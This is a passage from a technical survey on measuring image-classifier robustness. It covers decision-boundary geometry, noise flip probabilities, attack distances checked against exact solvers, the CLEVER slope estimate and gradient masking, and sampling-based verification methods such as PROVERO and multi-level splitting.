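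Newer measurements show that the flat picture is incomplete. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. A linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, because any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to the boundaries with all nine rival classes. The networks' boundaries must bend, because they were close in all 50 directions, and their distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next.

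Decision boundaries bend more within these subspaces than within random ones, which may be why slices along random directions look flat. There are more dangerous directions than the example suggests, but random noise still puts only about 1.6% (50/3,072) of its squared length into a 50-dimensional subspace.

### What a run without flips proves

If the flip probability is p, the chance that n independent draws show no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3.0. So if n samples show no flips, p is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 samples the limit is 0.3%, roughly a hundred times the true value in the example. Medical researchers use the same rule for trials in which no patient has a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment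 does not cause the side effect.

An upper limit on the flip probability does not guarantee a minimum stability radius. Suppose a second model agrees with the first everywhere except at distances between 0.01 and 1 from x, where it always gives a wrong label, so its stability radius is 0.01. The chance that a noisy copy falls within distance 1 of x is less than 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰, so no feasible number of samples could distinguish the two models. Smaller noise would expose this flaw, but it could still miss a narrow spike of wrong labels, and it would be even less likely to cross the flat boundary.

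The radius can be estimated from noise by assuming the boundary is flat. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found the noise level σ at which a model mislabels 1% of an image's noisy copies. A flat boundary would then be 2.33σ from the image. In the example, this σ is 0.43, which gives the correct distance of 1. For most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images they tried, an attack found errors at a distance of about 2.33σ.

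Individual images can be very different, however. An ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". The flat formula estimates from this rate that the label is 0.246 away. An attack aimed at that label found it at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found another at 0.024. Using the noise estimate as a lower bound on the stability radius would therefore have overstated the radius by a factor of ten.

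One of their results needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a share μ of noisy copies are misclassified, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified input. At σ = 0.25 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.58. Observed flips can therefore prove that noisy images are fragile, but the result gives only an upper bound on the distance to an error, and it applies to the noisy copies, not to x itself.

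The same 1,000 draws without a flip do give a lower bound for the smoothed classifier. At 99.9% confidence, the flip probability is at most 0.69%, so the original label wins at least 99.31% of the votes. The smoothing formula then gives

R = 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.9931) ≈ 0.62

This certificate is valid even if the samples came from the second model, which has wrong labels close to x. That model mislabels an input 0.5 away from x, but its smoothed version still returns the original label there because the votes come from noisy copies about 13.9 away from that input.

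### When faults are random

Camera faults are not chosen to be the worst possible perturbation. If an input suffers only random faults, the nearest label change may never occur, and the flip probability is what matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related argument about training, that preparing a model for the worst case is overly conservative and that robustness to most perturbations can be a better goal than robustness to all of them.

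The reply is convincing for sensor noise when there is no attacker. Such noise includes shot noise, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) traces to the discrete nature of light. If the noise is independent across pixels with σ = 0.02, about 5 brightness steps, the boundary in the example is 50 standard deviations away and the label will never flip in practice. At σ = 0.25, a million images with the same margin would produce about 32 flips. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong label, so it can't be judged from a stability radius of 1 alone.

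Preparing for the worst case also has a drawback. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, including adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The noise columns below show each method's accuracy on clean images multiplied by the share of its correct predictions that stayed correct under uniform noise. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

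| Training | Right on clean images | Right before and after noise of ±0.03 | Right before and after noise of ±0.12 | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training would lower accuracy by about ten percentage points and bring no benefit for a product that faces only the weaker noise, but it does best under the stronger noise. A test with weak noise is also a poor guide to performance under attack. In the table, the network trained on random noise has the best score at ±0.03 but fails completely under attack.

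So the reply fails when someone has a reason to cause errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, compared random and adversarial perturbations at the same ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 network kept 99.3% of its correct predictions under uniform noise but 6.3% under projected gradient descent. An attacker limited to random noise may still succeed by trying repeatedly, which would take about 31,500 attempts on average in the worked example.

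Random faults can also be dangerous without an attacker if they have structure. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the √d relation to noise that is correlated across pixels. What matters is the share s of the noise's total variance that lies in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The noise has to be longer than the worst-case change by a factor of about 1/√s. Independent noise spreads its variance equally over all directions, so s = 1/d and the factor is √d. If more of the variance points at the boundary, the advantage of high dimension shrinks. In the example, keeping the total variance at 192 and changing only its direction gives these results:

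| Share of variance perpendicular to the boundary | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| 1/3,072 (independent noise) | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 10% | 41% |

Many everyday faults affect pixels together. A change in lighting brightens or darkens the whole image, and motion blur mixes neighbouring pixels along one line. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that random perturbations represent medical use better than worst-case ones, and their results show that random faults can still be severe. They tested two networks on images of colorectal tissue. The smaller one was right on 91% of clean images, but only about 40% of each network's predictions stayed the same under motion blur. Between 63% and 77% stayed the same when brightness changed.

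Training against noise or attacks doesn't reliably help with such faults. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55% of images correctly under the most severe contrast change, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly when they added heavy Gaussian noise themselves, but only 10% when they used a benchmark's published copies, which had also gone through JPEG compression. People find the two versions hard to tell apart.

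A flip probability also depends on the distribution of the perturbations, and Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely know this distribution. They therefore trained a generator to find the most damaging noise distribution within the 8/255 limit. Between 87% and 95% of correct predictions stayed the same under this noise, depending on what information about the image the generator could use, compared with 99.3% under uniform noise.

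The true minimum survival rate is probably lower than the search found. The search found 95% survival under noise that adapts to each image and 91% under noise that ignores the image. Adaptive noise should do at least as much damage, so the search must have missed more damaging distributions. If every distribution within the limit is allowed, the minimum equals the worst-case figure, because a distribution can put all its probability on the worst perturbation. The argument from random faults therefore needs physical evidence that rules out the damaging distributions.

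Simulated faults are a weak substitute for that evidence. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites experiments in which robustness to the usual synthetic corruptions did not correlate with robustness to natural ones. It also found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. A developer who wants to rely on a flip probability should measure the faults of the actual camera or scanner and draw the test perturbations from those measurements.

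## Attack distances and slope estimates checked against exact answers

Unlike random noise, an attack uses the model's gradient to find the input change that moves the scores fastest. Measuring how far the resulting attack distance exceeds the stability radius requires an exact solver, and exact solvers finish only on small networks.

### How a search produces an attack distance

The fast gradient method, the simplest gradient attack, takes one step that moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction makes the model's current answer less likely. The linear classifier from earlier has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so its score at x = (2, 1) is 5. Both weights are positive, so under the ℓ∞ norm the attack lowers both coordinates by ε and the score falls to 5 − 7ε.

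Bisection uses this yes-or-no test to estimate a distance. The label changes at ε = 1, where the score is −2, but not at ε = 0.5, where the score is 1.5. The next midpoints are 0.75 (changes), 0.625 (does not), 0.6875 (does not) and 0.71875 (changes). After these six trials, the estimate is between 0.6875 and 0.71875. The true radius is 5/7, or about 0.714.

One step is enough here because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, so projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after every small step.

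Bisection is less reliable with an attack than with an exact solver. An input within ε that changes the label is also inside every larger ball, so an exact solver's answers switch from "no" to "yes" only once as ε grows. But an attack may succeed at 0.02 and fail at 0.03 because the search took a different path in the larger ball. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) first shrank the radius by a quarter at a time, for up to 30 steps, and then bisected for 20 more. They also changed the attacks to return the closest label-changing input found at any stage.

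Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call attacks of this kind fixed-budget attacks, because they look for an error within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change directly. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which aims at a chosen wrong class and minimises

distance from x + c · (highest score − target class's score)

The second term is zero once the target class has the highest score. The attack tries several values of c, because the search stays close to x and never changes the label if c is too small, and changes it at a needlessly large distance if c is too large. Once every test point has an attack distance, the empirical robust accuracy at any radius ε is the share of points that the model classifies correctly and whose attack distance exceeds ε.

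An evaluator can also run a pool of attacks on each point and keep the smallest distance. Cinà and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all under the same limit on model queries. They scored each attack against the smallest distances found by the whole pool. For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the pool's smallest distances are 0.02 and 0.10. These are on average 0.04 below the larger distance, 0.10. An attack that finds 0.03 and 0.10 is on average 0.035 below it, so its score is 0.035/0.04, or 0.875.

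In the same experiment, Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in attack code, and different implementations of the same attack gave markedly different results. Many implementations returned the last input they had tried instead of the closest one that changed the label. A perfect score means only that an attack matched the best results from the pool of 102 implementations, all of which could have missed a closer label change.

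### A small digit network with exact answers

In an early study, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared attack distances with exact distances. They tested an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights, 24 neurons in each hidden layer and 97% accuracy, along with an adversarially trained copy. They chose ten images and targeted each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 runs for each network and norm.

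Each run started from the Carlini–Wagner attack distance as the upper limit and zero as the lower limit. Reluplex, the exact solver described earlier, then narrowed the gap by bisection until the limits were within 0.001 of each other. These are the averages over the runs that finished:

| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack distance | Exact distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
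| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |

The paper's headline claim that the attack comes within 12% of the optimum leaves out more than half of the ℓ∞ runs on the ordinary network, and it is unknown how close the attack came to the optimum on those runs. The averages imply that the 52 unfinished runs had a mean attack distance of about 0.078, compared with 0.042 for the finished ones, so the omitted runs were not a random selection.

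Individual errors can also be much larger than the average. Carlini and colleagues report that in many runs the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's. At 40%, the attack distance was 1.67 times the true one. These errors occurred because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The attack found the exact answer when the team first moved the image slightly towards it, but starting from random nearby points did not help much.

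These errors were also correlated across target digits, so when the attack did badly for one target, it often did badly for others on the same image. For one image of a 9, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. The stability radius is the distance to the nearest wrong class, so an evaluator can estimate it by attacking all nine wrong classes and keeping the smallest distance. The relative error of that estimate is at most the attack's relative error on the nearest class. It would usually be lower if the errors were uncorrelated, but correlation removes much of this benefit.

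The attack was much better at comparing the two networks. On the 35 runs that finished for both, adversarial training raised the exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the attack distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. An evaluator without a solver would have reached almost the same conclusion about the benefit of the training. However, the exact distance shrank in 7 of the 35 runs.

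### Seven attacks on eighteen networks

Marro and Lombardi carried out a much larger test. They trained three small architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, each in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with extra steps that make exact solving easier. The resulting 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. After removing images on which the solver crashed, they had 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images.

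They ran seven attacks on every image, one of which only added uniform noise, and kept the smallest ℓ∞ distance. They used MIPVerify, the solver from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, for the exact answers, with up to two hours for the main run on each image. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours. A faster version of the seven attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, or less than a second for each image on each network.

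With the stronger settings, the pool overestimated the stability radius by 4.09% on average for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. With the faster settings, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computation brought no gain on CIFAR-10. The average overestimate for each search on its own, with the stronger settings, shows how much the pool contributed:

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
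| All seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method (a close relative) | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| Fast gradient method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |

DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on MNIST. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an input with a different label and follows the boundary towards the original. It was mediocre on MNIST by itself, but removing it from the pool raised the error from 4.1% to 6.8%, evidently because it succeeded on images where the others got stuck. Removing both uniform noise and the fast gradient method made almost no difference.

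A consistent overestimate would be harmless, because the evaluator could correct for it. Marro and Lombardi therefore fitted a straight line between attack distances and exact distances. The average R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was between 0.990 and 0.998, depending on the dataset and settings. Even with an R² of 0.992, the typical error around the line is about 9% of the spread in radii between images (√0.008 ≈ 0.09).

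Results varied between networks. The worst was an adversarially trained MNIST network with 3,098 parameters, where the pool overestimated distances by 8.8% with the stronger settings and 9.5% with the faster ones. Fewer than half of the attack distances on this network were within 1/255 (one brightness step) of the exact answer, compared with 98% for CIFAR-10.

Even if an attack overestimates every radius by only 4%, it wrongly passes points at ε = 8/255 when their true radius is between about 7.7/255 and 8/255. The miss rate subtracted in the earlier lower bound on robust accuracy depends on how many test points fall in that range.

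The team also used the exact answers to turn attack distances into cautious estimates of the true radii. They fitted a line that 99% of the true radii should exceed, then checked it on images left out of the fit. They ran 36 of these tests, using two settings for each of 18 networks. In 35 of them, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the true radii fell below the line on average, close to the intended 1%. In the other, 4.1% did. The method gives a lower estimate with a known error rate over similar images, but no proof for any single image. Because the fit requires exact answers, the method can't be used on the large networks where people would most want it.

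### Why the result may not carry over to large models

Both comparisons used networks that an exact solver could handle. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that were accurate enough but still solvable. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 networks still classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly, compared with about 95% for the ordinary network in the noise experiments above. They also spent about three months tuning the attacks, which few developers would do.

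The analysis excludes images that the solver did not settle. These made up 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases on average, but 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If attacks do worse on images that are hard for the solver, the published averages are too low.

For all six architectures, the attack pool did worse on the adversarially trained network than on the normally trained one. With the stronger settings, the average overestimate rose from 1.6% to 4.4% for one CIFAR-10 architecture and from 4.5% to 8.8% for one MNIST architecture. The adversarial training was mild, with perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 instead of the usual 8/255, so models built to resist attacks could show even larger errors. However, Carlini and colleagues found no such difference between their two networks.

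On large models, an attack can be checked only against a better attack, and the results of such checks have been discouraging. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack and used it to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the earlier evaluations had overestimated robust accuracy at a fixed radius by more than 10 percentage points in most cases. These errors are not directly comparable with the 2% to 5% errors in distance.

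AutoAttack contains two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this diversity, its fixed settings and its automatic convergence checks. It remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that robustness figures are very sensitive to how an evaluator configures the attack, which is why fixed settings matter.

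A standard attack can still have the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add dummy classes to a model. AutoAttack tries to make any other class score higher than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to raise. But the defence treats the dummy class as a stand-in for the correct answer, so the attack stops with the final label unchanged and the evaluation severely overestimates robustness. An evaluator has to define a label change by the output of the complete deployed system and aim the attack at changing that output.

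Adapting an attack to a particular defence has traditionally taken expert work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They gave AI agents the paper and code for each defence and asked for a program that breaks it. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 simplified teaching versions but only 13% of 51 real research implementations, where the best agent broke 21%. These figures describe the models of early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The paper also counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

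Any report of an attack distance should therefore include the date of the measurement and a description of the attacks used. Better attacks can only lower the distance, and a developer who keeps the test set can rerun the measurement when new attacks appear.

### Counter-Attack, a check at inference

Marro and Lombardi became interested in attack distances through a proposed inference-time check called Counter-Attack, which attacks the model on every input it receives. If the attack finds a label change within ε, the system flags the input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise, it returns the prediction.

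With an exact attack, this is the certified inference-time check described earlier, so an attacker who moves an input by at most ε cannot change its label without triggering a flag. The printed theorem refers to attacks of radius ε or more, but the proof covers radii up to ε. The guarantee also extends to other norms at a different radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, an exact check at an ℓ2 radius of 1 also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1/√3,072, or about 4.6 brightness steps.

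The paper's new result concerns attackers with a budget larger than ε. The defender's check, deciding whether any label change exists nearby, is NP-hard. To beat it, the attacker must find an altered input that has a different label and no label change within ε of it, so each candidate needs its own exhaustive check. Marro and Lombardi proved that the attacker's problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP. Counter-Attack therefore gives the attacker the harder problem. Usually the defender has it, since training a network to be stable at even one point is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while attacking it is only NP-complete.

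This describes the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect the check to be easy to fool in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε. An exact check is also far too slow for most uses, because their solver could take two hours on a single image for a network with a few thousand parameters.

With a heuristic attack, only the flags are guaranteed to be correct. A flagged input is known to have a label change within ε because the attack found one, but an unflagged input may have one that the attack missed. If a method that proves lower bounds replaces the attack, every unflagged input is stable, but some flagged inputs are stable too. A system can run both methods and use an exact solver only for inputs that neither method settles.

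The small average errors only weakly support the heuristic version, because Marro and Lombardi measured them on ordinary test images, whereas an attacker can choose inputs on which the search fails. An offline measurement avoids this problem because its test points come from the data distribution rather than an adversary. The evidence therefore supports using attack distances to measure a model before deployment much more strongly than using them to screen hostile inputs.

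### CLEVER, an estimate of the steepest slope

Attacks give no lower bound on the stability radius. Weng and colleagues tried to estimate one in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their score, CLEVER, follows the Lipschitz argument and divides the predicted class's lead over a rival by L, the steepest slope of that lead within a ball around the image. The result therefore holds only inside that ball.

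CLEVER estimates L by sampling:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the lead and its norm, which is the slope there in the steepest direction. Keep the largest of the 1,024.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted upper end is the estimate of L.
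5. Divide the margin by the estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The procedure needs 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. The smallest result over all rival classes is the image's score.

Weng and colleagues fit a curve because the largest slope in a sample is usually below the true maximum, and underestimating the slope overestimates the radius. Under a theorem from extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, can only approach one of three types of distribution, if they approach any. Only the reverse Weibull type has a finite upper limit, which a maximum slope must have. They tested the fit and, for nearly all images, could not reject it. But the test compares the curve only with the sampled maxima, so it cannot detect a steep region that no sample reached.

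That danger is serious in high dimensions. In a ball of radius 5 in 3,072 dimensions, 999 of every 1,000 random points are more than 4.98 from the centre. CLEVER scores for CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 were mostly below 1, so these estimates of stability close to the image relied on slopes measured far from it. A steep region close to the image would make the true L large, but the samples would almost certainly miss it.

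Weng and colleagues had no exact radii to compare with, so they checked the CLEVER scores against attack distances, which a valid lower bound never exceeds. If a score is higher than the attack distance, the attack has found a label change inside the radius that CLEVER estimated to be safe. The mean score was below the mean attack distance in most of their tests. On ImageNet under ℓ2, however, the score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance for 15% to 25% of images on the Inception-v3 network, depending on the target class, and for up to 4% on two other networks. Some mean scores were also too high. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as the target, the mean score was 0.60 and the mean attack distance was 0.26.

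Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a simpler slope estimate, which divides the change in a model's outputs under attack by the size of the input change and averages this ratio over many images. Dividing an output's distance from the decision boundary by the average ratio gives an approximate radius. In Kent's example, the distance is about 0.47 and the ratio is 25, so the radius is about 0.019. Kent acknowledges that this substantially overestimates the certified radius, because it uses the average slope where a guarantee needs the maximum. Kent argues that a larger radius within which the model is very probably safe can be more useful than a tiny proven one. But the probability that the model is safe within that radius can't be determined from the average slope alone.

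### Gradient masking and the dispute over CLEVER

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero, tiny or misleading even though label-changing inputs exist nearby. Gradient attacks then fail, so the model looks robust. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argued that masking also makes CLEVER's estimates too large.

The counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit, which hardly alters the image. The output is flat between the steps, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore gives the model the highest possible score, as it would a constant model, but the network is about as easy to fool as before.

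CLEVER's theorem requires a function with a finite maximum slope, but a staircase has vertical jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. Samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. For an image with 3,072 coordinates and 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to be extremely narrow, but nothing in the argument limits how narrow they can be.

Goodfellow also pointed out that rounding in real computers turns any non-constant function into a step function. Saturated units can have gradients that the computer rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a good score could mean either that the model is robust or that the measurement failed. The broader objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", applies even without masking.

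Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argued that CLEVER is for designers who can see the whole model. A designer who knows that a layer rounds its input can run the layer normally but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. This works because the rounded image is almost the same as the original. They added that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that sampling many points should escape masking confined to a small region.

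They tested the repair on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. One version reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another applied JPEG compression. These are average ℓ2 scores:

| Target class | No extra layer | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack distance, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

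The rounding layers no longer raised the score, so the reply works against the staircase, but only when the evaluator knows about the masking. *Auto-ART* cites a later finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can cause gradient masking under some settings, and a network trained this way has no rounding layer for the evaluator to replace.

The reply also does not answer the broader objection. The repaired score is still an estimate from samples, and in the original experiments some scores had already exceeded known attack distances without any deliberate masking. The same paper introduced a second version of CLEVER that also estimates the curvature of the lead, but it still depends on a sampled maximum.

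Masking therefore affects both attack distances and CLEVER scores. When masking defeats an attack, the resulting distance may be far above the stability radius, but it is still a valid upper bound. A CLEVER score may be above or below the radius, and the output does not show which, so the score cannot replace a certified radius as a lower bound.

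## Estimating how often random perturbations change a prediction

An estimated flip probability can have a known error because it comes from counting flips among independent draws from a stated distribution. This is an advantage over attack distances and CLEVER scores, whose error is unknown unless the exact answer is available. However, rare flips take a great many draws to observe, so estimating their probability requires a lot of computation.

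### Counting flips

Plain Monte Carlo estimation runs the model on N randomly perturbed copies of an input, counts the k copies whose label changes, and reports k/N. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for test points, also applies to perturbations of a single input. To be within ε of the true flip probability, except with a failure chance of at most δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

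Here ε is the error in the estimated probability, not a perturbation radius. With ε = δ = 0.1, ln(2/δ) = ln 20 is about 3.0, and dividing by 2ε² = 0.02 gives about 150 samples. Estimating the probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, apply this bound to explanations. A feature attribution selects the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction, such as a quarter of the 196 patches in a photograph. They show the model only those patches, add at most r others at random, and measure how often the prediction stays the same. With 150 draws per explanation, they obtained useful guarantees for additions too large for an older smoothing-based method to guarantee anything. Their guarantees also apply to the original model instead of a smoothed one.

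If no draw changes the prediction, a smaller sample of N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) is enough, or 22 draws at the same settings. Jin and colleagues say this certifies "hard" stability, which they define as no allowed addition changing the prediction. But 22 draws without a change show only that at most 10% of additions change it, with 90% confidence.

The exact Beta limits are tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when flips are rare, but estimating the probability of very rare flips takes many model runs under any formula. In the earlier example of a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, one noisy copy in 31,500 changed the label. Estimating that probability to within about 10% of its value requires around 100 observed flips, or about 3.2 million model runs for one image.

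Estimating the average flip probability over the whole data distribution takes far less computation than estimating it for each image. Perturbing each of 10,000 test images once gives 10,000 independent yes-or-no results, enough to estimate the average to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Drawing 150 perturbations per image takes 150 times as much computation, and the main benefit is learning which images are fragile.

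### Testing against a limit

Often a developer only needs to know whether the flip probability is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that checks this. The user chooses a limit θ, a tolerance η and a failure chance δ. If the true flip probability is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is above θ + η, PROVERO returns "no" with at least that probability. There is no guarantee between θ and θ + η. The method assumes only that the draws are independent, so it also works on models that use random numbers internally.

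PROVERO saves samples by trying easy comparisons first. Suppose the limit is 10%, the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points and the true flip probability is 30%. In the paper's illustration, the tool first tests whether the probability is below 3% or above 6%. A result above 6% doesn't show whether the probability exceeds 10%, so the tool then tests whether it is below 15% or above 25%. A result above 25% shows that the probability exceeds the limit, without estimating its exact value. If the true probability is close to the limit, the tool has to keep narrowing its intervals and the saving disappears.

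Baluta and colleagues report that the tool needs 4,246 samples for this example, compared with 55 million for estimating the probability directly. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because by Hoeffding's inequality direct estimation would need only about 10.6 million samples for the same accuracy. That is still about 2,500 times as many as the tool needs.

The meaning of a "yes" depends on the tolerance as well as the limit. In one set of PROVERO's tests on MNIST networks, the limit was 0.01% but the tolerance was 0.1%, so a "yes" excluded only flip probabilities above 0.11%. PROVERO's guarantees are valid, but it uses more samples than necessary. These tests used about 80,000 samples per image on average, while an ordinary binomial test could give the same two guarantees at 99% confidence with about 10,600, by answering "yes" if at most four flip.

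In tests on 33 MNIST networks, the incomplete certifier ERAN gave no conclusion for more than half of the images at ℓ∞ radii above 0.05. PROVERO gave a definite result in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left open. PROVERO solves an easier problem, so this does not make it a better certifier. A positive result from PROVERO allows some label changes within the ball, whereas one from ERAN rules them all out.

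PROVERO was also useful for ranking images by how easy they are to attack. For each image, the team found the largest ball for which the tool still returned "yes" at a limit of 0.1%, and compared its radius with attack distances. Over 38 networks, with 25 images each, the average correlation was 0.86 for projected gradient descent and 0.84 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, though it was as low as 0.39 for individual networks. An evaluator who can't compute gradients could use this radius to rank images roughly, but not to estimate the attack distance.

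Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) proved in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that deciding exactly whether the flip probability is below a limit is PP-complete. PP contains every problem in NP, so allowing a small share of label changes does not make exact verification easier in the worst case. Sampling is practical because its answer is allowed to have some chance of error and to be unreliable when the flip probability is near the limit.

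Huang and colleagues propose a test based on the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. It needs more than 9(1 − ε)/ε samples, where ε is now the limit on the flip probability, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 9,000 samples. The printed cutoff needs correcting because it uses a variance where a standard deviation belongs. With a limit of 1% and a permitted error of 5%, a model whose flip probability is exactly at the limit would pass the printed version of the test about 43% of the time.

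### Multi-level splitting for rare flips

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multi-level splitting, a method physicists developed for rare events. The method breaks a rare label change into a chain of more likely events and multiplies their probabilities. It tracks the original class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, and the label changes when this difference reaches zero.

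1. Draw 10,000 perturbed copies of the input and record the lead in each.
2. Set a bar that only the 10% of copies with the smallest leads pass.
3. Discard the rest, and duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 copies again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back over the bar. A standard rule, Metropolis–Hastings, accepts or rejects the remaining steps so that the copies follow the original noise distribution, restricted to the region past the bar.
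5. Set a stricter bar and repeat until the bar reaches a lead of zero. Multiply the shares that passed at each stage.

In the flat-boundary example, the noise has σ = 0.25 and a copy changes its label once it has moved a distance of 1 towards the boundary. The chain would look like this:

| Stage | Movement needed to pass | Share that passes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 10% | 0.1 |
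| 2 | 0.58 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.00 (the label flips) | 31.7% | 0.0000317 |

If step 4 worked perfectly, the final product would typically be off by about 6%. By comparison, 50,000 plain draws would contain 1.6 flips on average, too few for a useful estimate.

However, step 4 takes a lot of compute because nearly every small step needs a model run. Webb and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps per copy on their smallest network. At that setting, the four rounds of movement in the example would take about 40 million runs, while plain counting reaches the same accuracy with about 8 million. Splitting becomes worthwhile when flips are much rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability adds only one stage. For a flip probability of one in ten billion, splitting would take about 90 million runs and plain counting about a trillion.

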